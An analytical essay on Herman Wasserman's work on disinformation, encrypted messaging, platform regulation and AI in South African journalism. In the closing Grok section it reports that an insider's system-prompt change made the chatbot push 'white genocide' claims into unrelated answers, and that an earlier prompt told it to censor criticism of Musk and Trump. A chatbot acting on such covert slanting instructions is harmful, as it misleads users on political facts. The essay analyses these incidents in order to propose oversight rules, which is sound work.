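### Why Facebook's rules do not transfer to WhatsApp

Most moderation rules depend on a company being able to see what people post. WhatsApp, which has more than two billion users, encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and the recipients can read them. Fact-checkers often learn about a false story only if a user forwards it to them, and their correction may never reach the people who saw the original.

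Rules made for one country are also hard to apply in another, because people use the same encrypted service in very different ways, which Udupa and Wasserman call "lived encryptions". In Cameroon's English-speaking regions, officials stop travellers at checkpoints and look through their phones, so encryption offers little protection. In South Africa, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales found that young people avoid correcting their elders in family groups because it would seem disrespectful. Members of Operation Dudula, a South African anti-immigration movement, circulate reports of crimes by immigrants and take care to present them as factual. Fact-checking does little to counter true stories selected to stir hostility toward immigrants.

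The concept covers some problems that encryption does not cause. Contradicting a grandmother in a family group would be just as awkward if the company could read every message. Much of the difficulty comes from closed groups and the trust within them. Removing encryption would not change that trust, but it would expose everyone to surveillance.

In the policy article *Policy Directions on Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech* (Alphonso, Barbosa et al., 2025), Wasserman and his co-authors urge governments to leave encryption alone. They suggest better tools for users to report abuse, access for researchers to messages that WhatsApp labels "forwarded many times", and analysis of metadata, such as who sent a file to whom and how large it was. They admit that organised campaigns can flood a reporting system with false complaints. Metadata is also risky, because a list of who contacts whom could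 be nearly as useful to the Cameroonian police as the messages themselves. They say any surveillance must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, but that requirement protects people only where someone can enforce it.

### Decisions and falsehoods from abroad

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking partnerships, starting in the United States, and let users add notes to posts instead. CIPESA (2025), an African digital policy organisation, observed that the announcement did not mention Africa. In *Under the Influence*, CINIA's newsletter, Wasserman warned that global disdain for fact-checking and moderation might encourage authoritarian governments. Alphonso and colleagues later added that the change did not directly affect WhatsApp but set a precedent for weaker oversight.

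Meta planned to keep its fact-checkers outside the United States for the time being, according to Orembo and Wako's *Meta Discards Fact-Checking* (2025). In May 2026, Facebook users in Munich could still see warnings that users in Minneapolis could not, as Quillette's *The Science Disinformation Gap* (2026) described. This difference doesn't show that European law kept the warnings in place, because Meta's plan covered other countries too. It also doesn't test Wasserman's warning about how governments might behave. His case against self-regulation is stronger, because one American company could change the rules on its own, and African users and governments had no say in the decision.

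False stories also cross borders, as CINIA's investigation of the news aggregator Visegrád24 showed. Daily Maverick (2025) reported in February that the outlet had turned to South Africa after concentrating on Ukraine, the Israel-Hamas conflict and migration to Europe, and that its founder, Stefan Tompson, is half South African. CINIA then linked the outlet to a Polish state-owned development fund that Michrowski (2025), in *Unmasking Visegrád24*, put in the millions. CINIA's report also connects Tompson with South African commentators, according to The Lead's *How a Polish website drives fake news in SA*.

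Even a South African law perfectly suited to local conditions could have little power over a Polish outlet that posts on an American platform for readers around the world. Better moderation in isiZulu would not help much either when the posts are in English. Countries need to cooperate in cases like this, so Timcke and Schroeder call for international bodies and agreements alongside national rules.

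### When local rules serve repression

Governments can use "local conditions" as an excuse to silence people. Ncube and colleagues report that Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania have used vague "fake news" laws against journalists and activists. Jordan's 2023 cybercrime law carries prison terms and heavy fines, leaves terms such as "hate speech" open to wide interpretation, and has already discouraged legitimate criticism. Officials in these countries wrote the laws for their own countries, so local authorship does not protect people from being silenced.

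Wasserman agrees, and told Derome that the risk of abuse is "very real" where free expression and democratic debate are fragile. A law can still put reporters in prison even if the public supports it. In the student discussions that Madrid-Morales and colleagues ran, all but one of the Nigerian participants favoured legislation against fake news, even if it restricted personal freedoms.

Ncube and colleagues ask for transparent, narrowly defined laws that civil society helps to draft and judges review. These safeguards would do a lot to restrain a careless government but less to restrain a determined one, since judicial review protects critics only if the judges are independent, and a ministry can consult civil society groups and then ignore them. Ncube and colleagues concede that their proposals are "not straightforward" in many places. Timcke and Schroeder suggest relying on existing laws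 on defamation and incitement, but officials can use those against their critics too, much as they have used the insult laws that Wasserman criticises in his work on dignity.

A better answer is to regulate how platforms work rather than what people say. A law against false statements gives a minister many more ways to jail a journalist than a law that makes a platform explain how it ranks posts or lets users move their contacts elsewhere. Timcke and Schroeder mostly propose rules of this second kind, and they say that neither governments nor companies should become "arbiters of truth". Their terms freeze is riskier, because a regulator under political control could use it to bully a platform.

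Safeguards such as judicial review and narrow definitions are as necessary in Amman or Lagos as in London. Local conditions are a good reason to hire moderators who read Tigrinya, but they cannot justify imprisoning someone for criticising the president. Wasserman's position on platforms therefore needs the same structure as his media ethics, with a minimum standard that applies everywhere and room to adapt above it.

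Local conditions also vary within the Global South. In The Conversation, Wasserman warned against treating it as a monolith, pointing to differences between countries in the same region and between groups in the same country. *Who is Responsible for Stopping the Spread of Misinformation?* (Tully, Madrid-Morales and colleagues, 2022), a study of six African countries that he co-wrote, notes a growing view among researchers that no single approach will work in all contexts. A national government is therefore only one judge of what local conditions require. In Cameroon, for example, the officials who search English-speaking passengers' phones would judge this very differently from the passengers.

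## What he says about AI, and how well the evidence supports it

Wasserman's public statements about AI concern information and journalism, and he usually treats the technology as less important than the society that uses it. Ncube and colleagues take this view in their 2026 volume. They write that generative AI and sophisticated chatbots are spreading fast, but that researchers still need to understand whom people trust, how they see the news and whether they regard local media as legitimate. This view helps explain why Wasserman proposed familiar remedies in his March 2025 talk on deepfakes and chatbots.

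He took the same approach two months later. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began producing replies about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The American news programme Democracy Now! interviewed Wasserman the next day, and the presenter, Amy Goodman, mentioned the chatbot just before introducing him. Wasserman talked about people rather than the chatbot. He said that AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group, had promoted the idea of white persecution for years by meeting Republican officials, appearing on Tucker Carlson's show and taking part in conservative conferences in Europe. If he is right, Grok repeated a claim that lobbyists had already popularised.

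Work on African elections mostly fits this emphasis. Benabid (2026), in *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*, describes deepfakes and automated campaigns as multiplying existing political and social tensions. Before South Africa's 2024 election, fears centred on realistic fake video and audio, according to Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024). In *AI and Africa's 'counterfeit' journalists*, the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, reports its researchers' finding that professional journalism was a defence against disinformation campaigns in that election. It also warns that professional media are losing money and staff.

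Even as a multiplier, AI can do a lot of damage. Gerhäusser and Schwikowski (2025) point out in *AI disinformation could threaten Africa's elections* that people can now make deepfakes cheaply and in endless numbers. Media literacy and investigative journalism take years to build, so Wasserman may be right about the underlying causes and still have little to offer an election official who faces a fake recording the night before a vote.

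### How South African journalists use AI

His most direct research on AI is *Navigating risks and rewards*, a 33-page study of newsrooms that he wrote with Karen Allen and Mbekela. They launched it in Johannesburg in April 2026. The study draws on survey data and interviews with journalists in print, broadcast and digital media. Allen, a consultant who also works with the Institute for Security Studies, led the research. CINIA published it with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, so Northern money again paid for research on Southern needs.

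Journalists told the researchers that they use AI for research, transcription, translation and summaries, and to draft headlines and social media posts. Most had little or no formal training, so they taught themselves or learned from colleagues. They knew the tools invent facts, and many checked the output by hand, which used up some of the time they had saved. They also worried that relying on AI would make their reporting bland.

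The foundation's two summaries of the study differ on how many South African news organisations have no formal AI policy. It is "most" in one summary and "many" in the other. Neither gives a percentage or the number of people surveyed. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of problem journalists face than of how common each one is.

Findings about jobs seem to depend on whom researchers ask. Allen and her co-authors found fears of displacement, particularly among experienced reporters and editors. *Generative AI's Impact on News Production in South African and Zimbabwean Newsrooms* draws on interviews with senior editors at leading newspapers, most of whom did not see AI as a major threat to jobs. AI's effect on employment would be hard to measure in any case, because the industry was already shrinking. South African newspaper circulation fell by 17.3% in 2024, according to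 The Media Online (2026).

Allen and colleagues recommend practical training, clear editorial guidelines, stronger ethical frameworks and AI tools for African languages and contexts. A British newspaper could adopt the first three almost unchanged. Radcliffe (2025), in *Journalism in the AI era*, also lists missing policies and training among the main problems for journalists across the Global South and emerging economies, so these gaps are not unique to South Africa. A more distinctive finding is that journalists reported AI tools struggling with isiZulu, isiXhosa and Sepedi, the first languages of millions of South Africans.

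By contrast, an earlier survey by CNTI (2025), an American research centre on news and technology, found in late 2024 that African journalists were more optimistic about technology than journalists in other regions. They were more likely to use it to summarise documents or improve their writing, and more likely to report that their organisations told audiences about such uses. But the African sample had only 109 people, 75 of them in Nigeria. Much of Nigeria's national press publishes in English, the language in which the tools work best, so journalists there could be optimistic while those who work in isiZulu are frustrated.

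### The case for local rules

Wasserman's work suggests an argument for local AI governance, though he has not set it out in this form. It has three premises:

1. Companies in other countries build most AI systems and decide how they behave.
2. These systems work worse, or do more harm, where language and context differ from those their makers had in mind.
3. The people who live with the effects should help set the terms.

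Few people would dispute the first premise, although African developers are building systems too. iAfrica (2026) reported in May that researchers at the University of Cape Town had built a language model trained on all 11 of South Africa's official written languages.

Support for the second premise comes mainly from people who use the tools. The Media Online reports that South African editors say AI misinterprets satire, local idiom and politically delicate subjects. Reporters complain that transcription software makes mistakes with non-Western accents. Ncube and colleagues write that automated moderation also removes some harmless posts because it misses cultural nuance.

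These reports are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. A journalist's experience depends on which product the newsroom uses and whether it pays for the better version, and models have improved so quickly that a complaint from 2025 may no longer apply. A more convincing test would give leading models the same news tasks in English and isiXhosa and have fluent speakers count the errors. Journalists' fears are even weaker evidence. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey covering 70 countries, 49% of journalists feared that AI would amplify misinformation because most models are trained on Western-centred data.

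Even a large language gap would not by itself justify local rules, since an American company could close it by training a better model. Digital rights activists reply that whoever chooses the data also chooses which problems AI will solve, and that more data from the same sources will repeat the same omissions. The Afrikaans newspapers Wasserman grew up with illustrate their point. A model trained on them would have written excellent Afrikaans but given very little information about how most South Africans lived. Under Wasserman's ethics of listening, its developers would have to find out what those newspapers had left out.

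Elega, Mohammed and Babatunde (2026) found mixed results when they studied four Nigerian tools in *Multi‐Method Analysis of Locally Built Artificial Intelligence Models Designed for Journalists*, although developers in the South might seem better placed to do this. ChatJourno helps reporters find ideas and write headlines and stories, while Dubawa Chatbot, MyAIFactChecker and ChatVE help them check claims. Fifteen journalists recorded their screens as they worked through each tool from sign-up to daily use. The researchers also interviewed five developers and compared the developers' aims with what the journalists found.

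The developers had sensible aims, such as faster verification and better drafts, and some of the tools were easy to use. Others had features that did not work. Several lacked up-to-date information, which is a serious fault in a tool for news. The researchers picked the four tools for their visibility and function, so the results may not hold for other African products. Because the journalists tested only Nigerian tools, the study cannot show whether a foreign chatbot would have done better.

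Local ownership does not remove dependence on other countries either. The US State Department partly funded MyAIFactChecker, and ChatJourno began with money from Luminate, an international foundation. Zimbabwean developers in Bulawayo built Alice, an AI newsreader, with speech technology trained on Western voices. They had to change spellings by hand and clone a voice to make it sound authentic. Dubawa has a more useful local advantage, because its chatbot draws on eight years of the organisation's own fact-checks across eight countries. A foreign company could not easily collect that material from the web.

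The third premise is a moral claim that is hard to put into practice because someone has to speak for the people affected. Governments usually do, but some benefit from the harms they would regulate. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power* describes autocrats who use AI to spread flattering illusions about themselves. A ruler who benefits from deepfakes has good reason to ban the opposition's while continuing to make his own.

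AI rules written by Africans may still neglect risk, even where leaders mean well. The African Union, which represents the continent's governments, has a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, but the Institute for Security Studies argued in April 2025 that African leaders were embracing AI's benefits without enough urgency about its dangers. Journalists, electoral officials and speakers of neglected languages would probably have asked for a different balance. The premise therefore supports including such people in drafting the rules, and a national policy that excludes them does not satisfy it.

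### Grok and the "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with a user's question. According to xAI, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up violence against white farmers when people asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service (Newsday, 2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbots normally vary their answers and Grok's answers made nearly identical points.

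Only xAI could correct the fault at its source. Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, noted that the South African government maintained there was no evidence of persecution, and users could post screenshots, but neither could change the prompt. Grok's replies about "white genocide" had largely stopped by the next day, and xAI restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder. xAI took almost two days to explain the change. In a statement that IT-Online published, it said the change had bypassed its review process and promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an employee in February, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

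Several South Africans thought the episode showed a need for local technology. In the Mail & Guardian's *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ misinformation shows need for African-tailored AI algorithms* (2025), Allen, who later led the newsroom study, called it a good illustration of why "we need an African AI or an indigenous AI". William Bird, director of Media Monitoring Africa, was concerned about Grok's training data, some of which comes from X. He also warned that a local system would need a huge data centre, a lot of energy and scarce skills.

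Grok's earlier answers are a reason to doubt that local technology would have prevented this failure. Before the change, it had linked farm murders to South Africa's high crime rate, a better answer that someone with access to its instructions then overrode. Foulds, Feldman and Pan similarly argue in *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* that people can deliberately abuse the methods that normally keep a chatbot from making harmful statements. An African chatbot would have the same weakness if one employee, or a minister, could rewrite its instructions.

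The remedy for this kind of failure is a general rule about company control, which would protect users in Toronto as well as Johannesburg. A law could require companies to have a second person approve every change to a widely used chatbot's instructions and to keep a complete public record that outsiders can check. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt, but the software developer Simon Willison found that the line did not appear in the prompt history the company had published. Wasserman's co-authors also argue for independent oversight when they defend co-regulation of platforms.

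Local knowledge would have mattered more if the error had been subtler. People noticed it quickly because Grok talked about South African farms in answers about baseball. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, few people in California would have noticed. A monitor in Johannesburg would be more likely to recognise a slanted account of farm murders, or know the history of "Kill the Boer", the anti-apartheid song that Grok kept mentioning. South Africa could require chatbot companies to employ such people and to answer urgent complaints from its Human Rights Commission within hours. That rule could shorten the next incident, though it would not have stopped the employee in May.

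Some proposed rules could make matters worse by obliging chatbots to treat baseless claims as one side of a debate. Daryl Swanepoel of the Inclusive Society Institute, a South African think tank, told the Mail & Guardian that regulators should require algorithms to present diverse perspectives. Grok's reply to Golbeck already did something like this, calling the genocide claim "highly controversial" and explaining what "some argue".

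Commentary from Wasserman's IDRC-funded project offers a better model, though it concerns American elections and doesn't discuss the South African incident. In *Grok AI*, Schroeder and Haller report that after Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, Grok wrongly told users that some states' deadlines for changing the ballot had passed. It repeated the error for more than a week. State election officials complained, and X then made Grok direct people with election questions to vote.gov, the federal government's voting website. The same principle applies elsewhere, but each country needs its own version. In South Africa, Grok would have to send voters to the Electoral Commission, and someone would have to check that it did so in isiZulu as well as in English.

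Schroeder and Haller also want companies to train AI on verified and diverse sources, and to test experimental systems in isolation before release. South Africa could write all of this into law, but xAI might decide that the market was too small to justify complying. The US government may not impose these requirements either. Bird observed in 2025 that Trump had rescinded Biden's AI guidelines and that Congress was considering a bill against AI regulation. African governments would have a better chance of getting xAI to comply if they demanded the same controls together and let each country name its own election authority, languages and monitors.
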